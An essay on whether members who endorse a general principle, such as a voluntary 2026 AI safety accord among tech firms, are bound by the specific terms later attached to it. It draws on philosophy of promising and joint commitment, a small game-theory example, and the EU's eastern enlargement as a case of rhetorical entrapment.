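# Whether a shared principle binds members who later object to its terms: voluntary safety commitments in AI and other industries

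## What it means to agree on a principle before its terms

On 29 September 2026, leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary one-page accord on AI safety with President Trump, promising internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The accord contained no dates. In December the six companies began making promises with dates, including one to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

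Companies and states often announce a shared aim before they decide how much each of them has to do, by when, and who will check. Industry safety codes and some federations have come about this way. When a member eventually reads the details and objects, the question is whether its earlier signature holds it to those details or only delayed its departure.

### Principles, terms and dissenters

A general principle states a shared aim or duty but leaves open what each member must do. Almost any AI company could sign the principle "Slow down when safeguards lag," and each could mean something different by it. The terms are the specific duties, thresholds, dates and checks that later give the principle content. In this example, the members would have to settle how to measure a lag, how much to slow down, and who decides.

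Principles and terms differ in degree. "Hire an external auditor" looks like a term, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out that the six companies had not settled who picks the auditor or which standards the auditor applies. A company could agree to hire an auditor and still object later to those details.

Endorsement is a member's public acceptance of the general principle before its terms exist. A later dissenter is a member that endorsed the principle but later objects to some or all of its terms. Withdrawal means openly leaving the commitment. A member that remains listed but quietly ignores the terms has not withdrawn, though the effect on everyone else may be similar.

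### Three senses of "binding"

A commitment binds a member morally if the member has a duty to keep it, legally if a court or regulator can enforce it, and practically if breaking it would harm the member too much.

A commitment can have moral, practical or legal force without having the other two. A firm that could break its word without anyone finding out still has a moral duty to keep it, but no practical reason to. A firm that signed under threat may have no moral duty to stay but still be too afraid to leave. If a regulator can fine a company a million dollars for a breach that earns it a billion, the company has a legal duty to comply but will probably commit the breach and pay the fine.

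For states at least, lawyers have worked out when an agreement becomes legally binding. The Institut de Droit International (1983), a learned society of international lawyers, held that when the status of an international text is uncertain, the parties' intentions decide it. Those intentions are inferred from the wording, the circumstances and the parties' later conduct. If states declared their intentions without wishing to bind themselves for the future, the text binds them only through estoppel, a rule that stops a party from going back on a position on which others have relied. US federal regulations (eCFR) make a similar distinction. A document that the parties meant to have "political or moral weight", but no legal force, is not an international agreement. The regulations give the Helsinki Final Act, the 1975 declaration on security and cooperation in Europe, as an example.

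Both rules concern states. A company's pledge usually falls under domestic law, where a court may apply other tests, but a public signature alone does not create a legal duty there either.

Trump called the September accord "morally binding", which concedes that it is not legally binding. Eric Barbry, a French lawyer whom AFP interviewed for CNA's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?*, asked who would punish a company for breach, but also thought that companies cannot simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation grow louder. If he is right, the codes have some practical force, but only while those calls continue.

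### Why a member objects, and what it can do

Suppose the firms that endorsed "slow down when safeguards lag" settle on a compute cap, a limit on the computing power a firm may use to train a model, and one of them objects. It may reject the principle, perhaps because it has come to think that nobody should slow down, or because it always thought so and signed for the publicity. It may accept the principle but have taken "slow down" to mean releasing models later, not training smaller ones. Or it may agree that a cap is a fair reading of the principle but find it too expensive, because it has just paid for data centres that would stand idle.

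The remedy depends on whether a firm objects to the principle, the meaning of the terms, or their cost. Redrafting will not satisfy a firm that rejects the principle. A dispute over meaning may be settled by argument or by someone with the authority to interpret the text. Money or a longer deadline will often resolve an objection about cost.

A firm that objects to the terms also chooses how to describe its objection. "We never understood it that way" sounds better than "we can't afford it", so firms are likely to present many complaints about cost as complaints about meaning. A rough check is to ask the firm which terms it would accept. If it names a version that would constrain it, it probably still holds the principle, but if it finds fault with every version, it probably doesn't. The check can fail because a shrewd firm can name a version that it knows the others will refuse.

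Whatever its reason, a later dissenter has four options. It can:

- comply anyway;
- get the terms weakened, either for everyone or through an exemption for itself;
- stay in without complying;
- leave.

Outsiders can easily see when a member leaves a pledge, but not when it weakens or ignores the terms. Members tend to weaken terms in drafting meetings, and when the terms are vague, a firm that ignores them is hard to tell from one that reads them generously. Counting departures therefore misses much of the dissent. A pledge may keep all its original signatories simply because nobody checks whether they comply.

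### Three firms and three sets of terms

A small example shows that the members of a group can all sincerely accept a principle even when there is no way of spelling it out that they can all accept.

Firms A, B and C all endorse "slow down when safeguards lag". The terms could be a compute cap, a waiting period between finishing one model and starting to train a stronger one, or an outside auditor's veto over risky training runs. B, say, owns the most hardware and would be hurt by a cap, C is catching up through quick successive models and would be hurt by waiting, and A fears letting an auditor see its methods. The numbers are each firm's gain or loss compared with having no agreement, counting both what the firm gives up and what it gains from its rivals' restraint.

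| Terms | A | B | C | Total | Dissenter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute cap | +3 | −2 | +1 | +2 | B |
| Waiting period | +1 | +3 | −2 | +2 | C |
| Auditor's veto | −2 | +1 | +3 | +2 | A |
| Average for each firm | +2/3 | +2/3 | +2/3 | | |

When the members endorse the principle, nobody knows which terms will be chosen. If A thinks all three equally likely, it expects to gain (3 + 1 − 2) / 3, or two thirds of a point, and the same is true of B and C. All three therefore have good reason to sign, and they do so sincerely. They don't need to think the odds are equal. If A puts the chance of the auditor's veto at *p* and splits the rest evenly between the other two, its expected gain is 2 − 4*p*, which is positive as long as *p* is below one half. A can think the veto is the most likely of the three outcomes, at 45%, and still sign in good faith.

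The firms then choose terms. Every option gives the group a total gain of 2 but leaves one firm worse off than it would be with no agreement, so that firm objects. Firms can therefore agree unanimously on a principle even when no set of terms is acceptable to all of them.

Voting doesn't settle the terms either. A and C prefer the cap to the waiting period, A and B prefer the waiting period to the veto, and B and C prefer the veto to the cap. Every option therefore loses to another by a majority, a pattern known as Condorcet's paradox. If the firms vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of voting picks the terms. A firm that loses such a vote can fairly object to the procedure as well as the result.

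When a firm signs a principle and then opposes the proposed terms, its opposition is weak evidence of bad faith if it would willingly accept other terms. Critics tend to conclude from such opposition that the firm never believed in the principle. In the example, however, B opposes the cap but would gain from either the waiting period or the veto, and can truthfully say so. The same is true of the dissenter in each of the other rows.

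Since every option has a positive total, the winners can still compensate the loser if the gains are transferable. Under the compute cap, A could pay B 2.5, which leaves A and B with +0.5 each and C with +1, so no firm dissents. Drawing lots among the three options might also help, since each firm's expected gain before the draw is two thirds of a point. But if the draw selects the cap, B still faces a loss of 2 and needs some reason to abide by the result.

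Taking turns has the same weakness. If the numbers are yearly and the firms apply the cap, the waiting period and the veto for a year each, every firm is 2 ahead after three years. But A is 4 ahead after two years and would lose 2 in the third. Whether it stays for that year depends on what it would lose by leaving.

The example shows only that such a case is possible. If C's −2 under the waiting period were +1, all three firms would accept the waiting period. Finding out how often real pledges resemble the table requires looking at their history. The table also doesn't cover what happens if B leaves and the other two continue, because its numbers compare each set of terms only with having no agreement.

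### Why anyone agrees in this order

One reason to begin with the principle is that the three firms would have agreed on nothing if they had insisted on settling the terms first, with each free to refuse. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known general account of such agreements, which he calls "incompletely theorized agreements." In them, people settle as much as they need to and leave the rest unsettled.

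*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) is mainly about courts. Judges with quite different philosophies can agree on who wins a case, and on some modest reason why, without agreeing on any deep theory of justice. They turn to particulars when an abstraction divides them, whereas firms that sign a pledge turn to an abstraction because the particulars divide them. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) covers both kinds of agreement. People who disagree about a great deal can write a constitution because they can agree on abstract formulations, such as freedom of speech or equality under the law. They then live under it by agreeing on particular doctrines and practices.

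*Bridging the Gap* (2021) applied the idea to AI policy. It proposed that people worried about AI's near-term harms and people worried about its long-term dangers could cooperate on shared policy goals without resolving their deeper disagreements.

This explains convincingly why people agree early, but it gives much less reason to expect the agreement to last. Once judges agree on the outcome of a case, the case is over, and they never have to settle their differences of theory. Firms that agree to "slow down when safeguards lag" still have to carry out the part they disagree about. People who draft a constitution also leave disagreements unresolved, but courts and legislatures can work them out later, and a citizen who dislikes a ruling cannot easily leave the country. Members of a voluntary pledge can withdraw from it, and they often have no court to settle what it requires.

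Members sometimes also start with the principle because nobody yet knows enough to write sensible terms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day of the September accord that the mechanism for addressing the risks was "still under discussion", as Rugaber and colleagues reported. Early endorsement also secures the members' agreement while each can still hope that the terms will suit it, as A, B and C all could. Some motives are less creditable, since a broad principle is easy to sign and may reduce the pressure on members. The psychologist Gary Marcus, quoted in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, read the accord as an agreement "not to be regulated".

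### Four views of the later dissenter

What, then, does an endorsement do to a member that later objects? There are four main answers.

- Endorsement creates a duty: a member that accepted the principle is morally obliged to accept any reasonable terms that give it content, even terms it would not have chosen.
- Endorsement constrains through argument and reputation: the member may owe nothing, but it has said things in public that make opposition embarrassing and expensive.
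- Endorsement only postpones departure: the member stays while staying is cheaper than leaving, and its signature changes little except the date on which the conflict comes into the open.
- Endorsement binds only when someone may settle the terms: a dissenter has to accept the outcome if the members gave a person, body or procedure the authority to decide, and otherwise it has merely agreed to keep talking.

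## The view that endorsing a principle creates a duty to accept its terms

When a company signs a safety pledge and later rejects the details, critics often accuse it of going back on its word. The accusation rests on a moral argument that they seldom spell out. It runs roughly like this:

1. A company that openly assures others of what it will do, knowing that they want the assurance, owes it to them to do it.
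2. A company that commits itself together with others cannot cancel the commitment alone.
3. What it committed itself to is the principle correctly understood, whatever it had in mind when it signed.
4. The terms are the principle correctly understood, so a company that rejects them breaks its word.

Philosophers have defended versions of the first three claims: T. M. Scanlon in work on promises, Margaret Gilbert in work on joint action, and Ronald Dworkin in work on constitutional law. The fourth claim is the weakest, but the other three also have problems.

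Suppose the firms that endorsed "slow down when safeguards lag" now propose two terms. By 1 March, each firm must have a procedure for pausing a training run, and an outside inspector must confirm that the procedure works. Firm D objects to the date and would prefer 1 September. Firm E objects to the external check, whoever the inspector is.

### Assurance

Scanlon published his principle of fidelity, also called Principle F, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Lewinsohn (2021), in *Limited Assurance*, quotes it in full. It has six conditions, in which A gives an assurance and B receives it:

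1. A deliberately leads B to expect that A will do a certain thing unless B lets A off.
2. A knows that B wants to be sure of this.
3. A is trying to make B sure, and has good reason to think the attempt has worked.
4. B knows all this about A.
5. A wants B to know it, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that too.

If all six conditions hold, A must do the thing, unless B agrees otherwise or A has some special justification. The last three conditions ensure that everything is done openly, so A owes B nothing just because B overheard a remark and built plans on it. A public signing ceremony easily meets these three conditions.

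Scanlon's test for a moral principle is whether anyone could reasonably reject it. *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises* (Thomsen 2011) explains how Principle F passes. People who seek an assurance have strong reasons to want it, because they want the thing to happen, not just to stop worrying about it. The burden on the person giving the assurance is slight, since anyone can avoid the duty by adding, "I may change my mind." A company would be very reluctant to put that sentence in a press release. But if it leaves the sentence out, it benefits from sounding firm and has little ground to complain when others hold it to what it said.

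D and E, however, assured the others only that they would slow down when safeguards lag, and neither mentioned 1 March. Principle F therefore gives the other firms a claim to the slowdown they were entitled to expect, but not to that date. E's obligation depends largely on the text it endorsed. The six companies that signed the September 2026 accord promised outside audits in it, so a signatory that now refused every auditor would be breaking that promise. A firm that endorsed only the five-word principle did not explicitly promise audits.

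It also matters who received the assurance. In *Promising by Normative Assurance*, Passi (2023) argues that a promiser owes performance to someone in particular. In Passi's example, if I promise my mother to water her flowers and don't, a neighbour may disapprove, but only my mother can forgive me. If D and E gave their assurance only to the other firms, those firms can release them. If they also gave it to the public, the other firms' consent isn't enough. Firms that announce a pledge at a press conference will find it hard to argue that they made it only to each other.

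Lewinsohn doubts that Principle F is true at all, and gives the example of Jacob, a high-school senior who knows his father is afraid he will enlist in a war. Jacob could promise not to, but instead he explains why he doesn't want to. He objects to how his country is fighting, he has shin splints, and he and his partner plan to go to university together. His father is reassured. Then the relationship ends, the enemy turns out to be worse than his own side, a friend dies in battle, and Jacob finds boots that protect his legs. He prepares to enlist. Jacob appears to have met all six of the principle's conditions, yet he doesn't seem to owe his father what he would owe if he had promised not to enlist.

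In corporate statements, a commitment is easy to confuse with an explanation of the company's reasons. A company may say that it takes safety seriously because accidents would ruin it, and its rivals may relax. If its reasons later change, it is in Jacob's position. The example is persuasive, and it means that fewer endorsements create a duty than Scanlon's principle suggests. A signed text in which firms say "we will" is much more likely to create one than a speech about values.

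Critics also find Scanlon's account circular. Suppose I promise to sell you my horse and have no other reason to sell it. You expect me to sell because I have a duty to, but under Principle F I have that duty only because you expect it. Scanlon replied, as Thomsen explains, that by promising, I show that I know about a different wrong, misleading people about my present intentions, so you can infer that I do intend to sell. His critics answer that this is the wrong kind of assurance, and they have a point, because a firm that sincerely intends in March to slow down may change its mind by June.

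A related problem, more awkward for pledges, is that Principle F creates no obligation to repay if a borrower has broken so many promises that nobody believes the next one. Scanlon accepted this result. In industry, it would mean that firms owe less when they are trusted less. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, also objects that Scanlon's theory leaves some people unable to make binding promises, and revises the theory. Under Passi's remedy, the promiser instead assures the other party that not performing would wrong them, which they can accept while doubting that the promiser will perform. This fits pledges better, because rivals often sign with little faith in one another and still feel cheated when one of them backs out.

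A firm that signed only for the publicity may have done wrong before any terms existed. *Scanlon's Principle M* (Lee 2010) reproduces a separate rule against getting others to act by leading them to expect a return that one doesn't intend to make, when one can foresee that they will lose heavily as a result. A firm breaks this rule if it signs to make its rivals slow down and never means to slow down itself. But the rule concerns deceit, and D and E may both have been sincere.

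### Commitments made together

Members of a pledge usually say "we", and for Gilbert this changes what they owe. A firm that decides alone to slow down can reverse the decision alone. To form a joint commitment, Gilbert says in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), each party must openly express its readiness to commit them all, together with the others. The commitment is in place once they all know that everyone has done so. *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert 2022) argues that each party needs the others' concurrence to leave early, because the commitment belongs to them together and is more than a set of personal commitments.

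On this account, neither D nor E may withdraw without permission, even if nobody has relied on them or lost anything.

The account gives less support to a duty to accept the terms. The firms jointly committed themselves to slowing down when safeguards lag, and if that commitment belongs to all of them, it is hard to see how some of them can fill in the details over another's objection. D can accept that it needs the others' consent to leave and still reply that they need its consent to set the date. John Locke held that people who form a political community thereby agree to follow its majority, but Gilbert's definition contains no such rule. The result is a stalemate in which no firm may leave or impose terms without the others' consent.

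E's refusal is harder to defend than D's objection, because Gilbert also holds that each party must do what it can, along with the others, to fulfil the joint commitment. D's objection still leaves the group many possible start dates. But if E's refusal makes it impossible to find out whether safeguards are lagging, E is obstructing the commitment it joined.

Michael Bratman, the other leading philosopher of shared action, thinks people can share an intention without being obligated to each other. Gilbert holds that people share an intention only when they are jointly committed to it, and that this commitment obligates them. For Bratman, a shared intention consists of personal intentions that mesh in the right way, which often but not always come with moral obligations. Bratman (2008) imagines two fans of Ayn Rand, the novelist who championed self-interest, who still sing a duet together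 after each has told the other "no obligations". He also mentions people who are coerced into taking part, and people who carry out ethnic cleansing together. A member of a death squad does not seem to have a duty to the other members to keep taking part.

Gilbert can answer that joint commitments create obligations of a kind that isn't essentially moral, so the killer may owe his colleagues something that he morally ought to ignore. That saves the theory but makes it less useful to critics who want to show that a later dissenter is acting wrongly. Lewinsohn notes that Bratman has used Scanlon's principle to explain why shared plans may give rise to obligations. If Bratman is right, saying "we" adds little beyond the assurance that members give each other.

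Bratman's position is stronger, at least for pledges, because firms ought to be able to cooperate on terms that leave each free to stop. But the members have to say that they are free to stop. Calling a pledge "voluntary" or "non-binding" isn't enough, since this often means only that nobody can sue. Few firms would announce a safety pledge with the words the singers used, "no obligations".

### What the words commit a member to

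A firm may admit that it owes the other members something but object that it never agreed to what they now ask. Dworkin answered a similar complaint about the US Constitution in a 1972 essay in The New York Review of Books. President Nixon had attacked judges for going beyond what the Constitution's framers meant by phrases such as "equal protection of the laws". Dworkin replied that Nixon misunderstood what people mean when they use such language.

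Suppose a father tells his children not to treat others unfairly. He probably has some examples in mind, but he expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of too. If one of them convinces him that something he considered fair was unfair, he will say that his instruction covered it all along. In Dworkin's terms, the father appealed to the *concept* of fairness, and his own theory of what fairness requires is only one *conception* of it. He could have laid down a conception instead, by listing his views on disputed cases or telling the children to follow Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism.

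The same reasoning applies to a firm that thought "slow down" meant releasing models later. If the best account of slowing down also covers training them, the firm endorsed that too, and what it had in mind when it signed is no defence. E has to argue that a good reading of the principle does not require inspectors, because never having imagined them is no excuse.

However, Dworkin's argument depends on a shared concept. His imagined community agrees on many standard cases of unfairness and tests disputed cases against them. Firms that sign "slow down when safeguards lag" may not agree on a single clear example of a lag, which would leave little shared meaning to interpret. The argument applies much better to a pledge whose members can all point to the same past accidents.

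The argument also gives no member's reading of the principle special authority. The father in Dworkin's example expects his children to decide for themselves what is fair. They aren't free to do as they like, because their answers can be wrong, but his can be wrong too. So either D, who thinks 1 September is soon enough, or the majority, which disagrees, may be mistaken. Under the Constitution, a court decides between competing readings, but even there Dworkin separated the question of which rights people have from the question of which institution should rule on them.

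He does leave a dissenter who has accepted a concept with one uncomfortable duty, which is to act on their own best conception of it even while others disagree. If D honestly believes that its safeguards are lagging now, it can't use the group's failure to agree on a date as a reason to carry on as before until September.

### Several reasonable ways to apply a principle

Dworkin's argument is strongest when a principle has a best reading that people can discover. People can't work out a date such as 1 March by interpreting "slow down when safeguards lag", so somebody has to choose one.

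The classic account of such choices is in New Advent's *Human law*, a translation of part of the *Summa Theologiae* by the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas. Aquinas held that human laws derive in two ways from natural law, the basic moral principles that he thought reason could grasp. Some follow as conclusions. For example, "one must not kill" follows from "one should do harm to no man". Others are determinations (*determinatio*), choices that make something general specific, as when a builder gives the general form of a house a particular shape. Natural law requires that wrongdoers be punished, but choosing the particular punishment is a determination.

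Aquinas held that conclusions keep some of the force of natural law, while determinations "have no other force than that of human law." If 1 March is a determination, its force comes entirely from whoever had the authority to choose it. Drivers must obey a speed limit of 60 even if 70 would have been just as reasonable, because a lawmaker chose 60. A voluntary pledge may have no lawmaker. D can therefore reject 1 March without betraying the principle, and the claim that the terms are just the principle correctly understood is false for a large share of the terms that firms argue about. Aquinas himself was explaining how laws that could have been different can still be laws, not defending dissenters, and he assumed that a ruler makes those laws.

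This argument does not depend on theology. John Finnis, who developed the idea of *determinatio* for modern legal philosophy, describes a natural law theory in *Natural Law and Legal Reasoning* as nothing more than a theory of good reasons for choice. He also thinks that the person who chooses is less free than it might seem. *Finnis on "Determinatio" and Traditions of Practice*, a commentary on his book *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, emphasises how far tradition limits the choice. Established practice in older industries could similarly narrow the options for a new one. If every comparable industry allowed a few months for such a procedure, D would need a special reason to ask for ten years.

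Henry Sidgwick's account of ordinary promises strengthens D's position. In *The Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian moral philosopher observed that a promiser normally pledges some particular means rather than the other person's ultimate end. If I promise to take your medicine to your aunt, I can't refuse because I've decided that it won't cure her. Members who endorse a general principle, however, pledge the end and leave the means open. They can therefore legitimately object to terms because they doubt the means will work, even though such doubts wouldn't excuse breaking an ordinary promise.

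But D and E did pledge to pursue the goal, so they must accept some means of achieving it. If I promise to have lunch with you this week, I can turn down any particular day, but if I turn down every day, I have broken my promise, even though no single refusal broke it. Similarly, a member may reject any one set of terms but not all of them.

A member may still reject every set of terms the others have proposed, since all the proposals may be bad, but it then has to propose terms itself. A firm that rejects every proposal and makes none of its own is treating the principle as if it required nothing.

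D passes easily because it has named a date. It would fail if that date were too late for the procedure to prevent the harm the firms were worried about. The exact day is a choice, but the principle requires one early enough to prevent that harm.

E is harder to judge. Reasonable firms can differ on who inspects, how often, and what inspectors may see. Whether anyone outside should check at all is closer to a conclusion from the principle. The principle applies only when safeguards lag, so somebody has to find out whether they do, and a firm that will lose money if they do is a poor judge of its own case. But a firm can slow down without being watched, and it can reassure people in other ways, such as publishing test results or protecting employees who report problems. So the principle doesn't strictly require an inspector, though it does seem to require some way for the others to tell, since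 they wanted assurance. E may refuse inspectors if it offers an alternative that would let outsiders detect a breach, but it can't use *determinatio* to justify refusing every method.

### "If the others do the same"

Firms often endorse a principle on the condition that their rivals comply. Such a condition limits what a firm has assured others of if the firm stated it openly or everybody understood it without being told. A private reservation does not limit that assurance, because the others could not have known about it.

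Conditional endorsements commit members to little. Suppose three firms each promise to slow down if the other two do. A firm breaks its promise in only three of the eight possible outcomes, those in which two firms slow down and the third does not. If none of them slows down, all three have kept their promises. With ten firms, a firm breaks its promise in only 10 of 1,024 outcomes, because nine firms have to slow down before the tenth is obliged to.

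One remedy is for all members to start on the same day unless one of them has refused by then. The date then matters much more than it first seemed, and D has a reason to accept one it dislikes. A condition that the others comply is also useless if nobody can tell whether they do. E cannot make its compliance depend on its rivals' conduct and then refuse to let them check whether it is complying.

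Thomas Hobbes went further and doubted that anyone should have to go first without a power to compel the rest, since "the bonds of words are too weak". But in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he says that a fear can cancel an agreement only if it arises from something new, such as a fresh sign that the other party will not perform. He does not accept a fear that someone already had when they promised as a reason for not performing. By this reasoning, a firm that knew its rivals were untrustworthy when it signed can't later use that as an excuse, but it can point to a rival that has since refused to comply.

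### When circumstances change

Aquinas allowed a similar excuse for promises in general. In *Lying*, another part of the *Summa*, he says that someone who breaks a promise did not lie if they meant to keep it when they made it, and may be excused if the people or facts involved have changed. He cites the Roman philosopher Seneca, who held that a promise binds only if everything stays the same. Taken literally, this condition would excuse almost everyone, because something always changes.

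Sidgwick considered a more moderate version, in which promises lapse when *material* circumstances change substantially, and complained that even this makes the duty much less definite. He thought nearly everyone would agree that the recipient of the promise ought then to release the promiser, but he found no clear answer in common sense if the recipient refuses. He also distinguished a change in the facts from a change in the promiser's view of them. Nobody should hand over a promised substance they have since recognised as poison, even if the recipient insists that it is wholesome. In milder cases, he could not say when a promiser should defer to the recipient's judgment.

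This matters for safety pledges because a firm may say "the situation has changed" when it has changed its mind. Lewinsohn mentions that one might add *force majeure* to Scanlon's list of justifications. This legal term refers to a dramatic and unforeseen event that the parties did not cause, such as a pandemic. A fire that destroys D's testing laboratory would qualify. A rival's release of a stronger model usually would not, because the firms could easily foresee competition when they signed.

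An excuse should also cover only what the change in circumstances justifies. The fire justifies a delay until D has rebuilt the laboratory. If an inspector leaks E's trade secrets, E has good reason to reject that inspector and demand better security, but no reason to reject inspection permanently.

### What a later dissenter still owes

The duty to give notice is the hardest to escape. Alongside Principle F, Scanlon has weaker principles that let people who have raised an expectation warn the others or compensate them for their losses instead of performing, as Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains. Bratman allows that a singer whose partner stops without warning might be justifiably surprised, even if the partner was free to stop. Jacob, too, should presumably tell his father before he leaves for the army. If rivals have postponed a model because of a firm's endorsement,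 the firm has to tell them it is backing out early enough for them to change their plans, not after it has released its own model.

If the firm publicly made a commitment with others, rather than only describing its own reasons, it also owes them an explanation of its objection. The explanation must address the principle, and if the real objection is cost, the firm must say so.

A firm that endorses a principle must also negotiate its terms in good faith, which some courts enforce as a legal duty in commercial dealings. Morally, this means proposing terms that would actually constrain the firm and accepting them if the others agree. The others can test whether the firm is bluffing by agreeing to the terms it proposes.

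These duties do not oblige a member to accept any particular terms or to stay forever. D can explain why it needs until September, offer to start then, and leave with proper notice if the others insist on March. E has far fewer options. If it will accept no check and can suggest no substitute, it has nothing to negotiate, and while its name stays on the pledge, it keeps giving an assurance that it doesn't intend to honour. It should tell the others and take its name off.

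## The view that past endorsement constrains through argument and reputation

On the second view, a firm that has praised a principle in public for two years may accept terms it dislikes because opposing them would openly contradict its past statements. Political scientists call this rhetorical entrapment. It can constrain even a firm that thinks it owes the other members nothing, whereas moral duties only constrain members that care about them.

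Past endorsement can constrain even a member that never meant what it said. Schimmelfennig (2001) used this idea in *The Community Trap* to explain why the European Union (EU) agreed to admit former communist countries when most of its members had reasons to refuse.

### Who opposed enlargement, and why

After communist rule collapsed in Central and Eastern Europe in 1989, the new governments there asked to join the European Community, later the EU. Of its twelve members, only Britain, Denmark and Germany wanted an early and firm commitment to admit them. The other nine, whom Schimmelfennig calls the "brakemen", tried to delay the decision.

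Both sides had selfish reasons. Spain, Portugal, Greece and Ireland gained most from the EU budget, about 80% of which went on farm subsidies and aid to poorer regions. The applicants' combined economy was only 3% the size of the EU's, but they had 44% as much productive land, so they would have claimed a lot of both. Economists estimated that the budget would have to grow by between a fifth and two thirds under the existing rules. France also feared that the new members would side with Germany. Germany wanted trade and stable neighbours, while Britain's Conservative government seems to have hoped that a larger Community would be a looser one.

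The EU members that opposed eastern enlargement had more bargaining power than its supporters. Most of the applicants did between 40% and 65% of their trade with the EU but accounted for no more than about 5% of its members' external trade, so they could hardly threaten to close their markets. Germany couldn't credibly threaten to form a rival bloc either, because it did over half its trade with its EU partners and only 9% with the East.

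The first agreements reflected this imbalance. From December 1991, the applicants signed association agreements that freed trade in industrial goods but made exceptions for farm products, textiles, coal, iron and steel, the goods in which they were competitive. The agreements described membership as the applicants' final objective but not as the Community's.

If only interests and power had mattered, things would probably have stayed that way. But in June 1993 the members' leaders agreed in Copenhagen that the associated countries "shall become members" once they had stable democratic institutions and a working market economy and could adopt EU law. In March 1998 the EU began detailed negotiations with five of them.

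### From commitment to entrapment

Schimmelfennig divides the process into three stages. In the first, rhetorical commitment, members publicly endorse a principle, often because doing so demands little of them. The Community's founding treaty invited other European peoples who shared its ideal to join, and allowed any European state to apply. Western leaders could safely repeat the invitation during the Cold War, when Poland could not accept it. François Mitterrand, who later became the most prominent sceptic of enlargement, had called the western Community a "second-best option" that could not represent the whole of Europe. In December 1989 the members' leaders named "overcoming the divisions of Europe" as their objective, but they did not explicitly promise anyone membership, so the principle still had no terms.

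In the second stage, argumentation, those who stand to gain from the principle cite it against those who would rather ignore it. The applicants said that they were returning to Europe and that keeping them out would betray the Community's founders. Hungary's foreign minister pointed out that the Community had admitted Spain and Portugal for political reasons, despite the economic problems. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, mocked governments that made tearful speeches on Sunday and opposed trade concessions on Monday. The supporters' own motives did little to weaken these arguments, because what they wanted happened to match the Community's stated principles.

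The third stage is entrapment, when opponents run out of respectable ways to say no. The brakemen could have rejected the principle, but their own membership rested on it. They could have attacked the supporters' sincerity, which might have worked against Britain, but Germany and the Commission plainly wanted closer integration as well as more members. Few would have believed an attack on Václav Havel's commitment to democracy. The brakemen could also say, truthfully, that the applicants weren't ready, but nobody was proposing to admit them yet.

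The supporters then asked for small steps that were hard to refuse. President Mitterrand felt morally awkward about resisting, according to the memoirs of his adviser Hubert Védrine. In 1991 France signed treaties with Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland that supported their hopes of joining, but it continued to obstruct any official commitment by the Community. Hungary's prime minister promptly announced his confidence in the French president's word. The Commission went beyond its instructions and added a line to the draft association agreements saying that the agreements would help the applicants join, and no member formally objected. Each step made the next one harder to oppose, and the brakemen, whose bargaining power lay in their ability to refuse, were increasingly unwilling to refuse in public.

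One observer of the summits noticed that leaders hardly argued about the goal of admitting new members but found it very difficult to agree on minor trade concessions. Past endorsement may likewise stop a later dissenter from opposing the next step outright, but the dissenter can still bargain over who bears the burden.

### Other explanations

Supporters of EU enlargement looked unlikely to win over the reluctant member states with large compensation, because the EU opened negotiations before anyone could calculate what the necessary reforms would cost, and the countries that paid most into the budget fiercely opposed raising its spending limit. Voters didn't force the decision, since public support for enlargement was low and falling, and no government had to fear losing an election by opposing it. The applicants also had no court where they could claim membership.

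The members may simply have believed in their principles, and the choice of candidates gives this some support. Freedom House, an American organisation, gave all five countries invited to detailed talks its best score for political rights and its second-best for civil liberties. Of the five left waiting, only Lithuania scored as well. But France and Spain held up the association agreements over beef and steel, which governments acting out of conviction would probably not have done.

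This evidence counts against the alternatives more than it proves entrapment. Schimmelfennig admits that he has no direct evidence that worries about credibility moved the brakemen. The main effect he predicts is silence, but governments may also stay silent because a promise is distant and low-stakes, especially when each can still veto the final treaty. Védrine's memoir helps, but it is one adviser's account of one of nine governments. Dirk Leuffen's introduction to a debate on the theory, *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis* (Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues, 2024), notes that other scholars think self-interest can explain the decision.

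Still, all ten applicants had joined by 2007. If the brakemen had agreed in principle only to gain time, the tactic failed.

### What the mechanism needs

Entrapment is most likely under four conditions:

- The members form a community. They expect to deal with one another for years, and the principle is part of what the group says it stands for.
- An audience is watching, and someone in it is willing to point out the contradiction.
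- The principle is clear enough to apply to the case.
- The member cares what the others think of it.

The EU of the 1990s met all four conditions unusually well, but industry pledges often won't. A company can leave a net-zero alliance far more easily than a country can leave the EU. Vague terms are also a problem, since a firm that endorsed only "slow down when safeguards lag" can tell its critics that its own tests show no lag.

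Members that comply may also be the ones that would have complied without signing, an effect known as screening. The brakemen are useful evidence because they were clearly reluctant.

### Turkey, Ukraine and the limits of shame

Turkey's attempt to join the EU shows how entrapment can start and stop. A 1963 agreement committed the Community to examine whether Turkey could join. EU leaders left Turkey off their list of candidates in 1997 and added it in 1999, although its human rights record had barely improved. Strategic worries and political changes in Germany and Greece better explain that decision, which entrapment can't account for.

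But once Turkey was a candidate, the EU had to judge it by the same political criteria as other candidates. In 2002 EU leaders promised to open negotiations "without delay" if Turkey met them. Turkey passed far-reaching reforms, and in 2004 the Commission recommended opening talks. Opponents still objected that Turkey was large, poor and mostly Muslim. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution, which many people took as a vote against enlargement too, but the talks opened that October.

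A year later, Turkey still refused to admit ships and aircraft from Cyprus, although it had agreed to extend its customs union to the island. Its opponents demanded sanctions, and its supporters no longer had a good reply. The EU suspended negotiations in eight areas. A member that invokes a principle against others therefore has to keep its own promises, or they can use the same argument against it.

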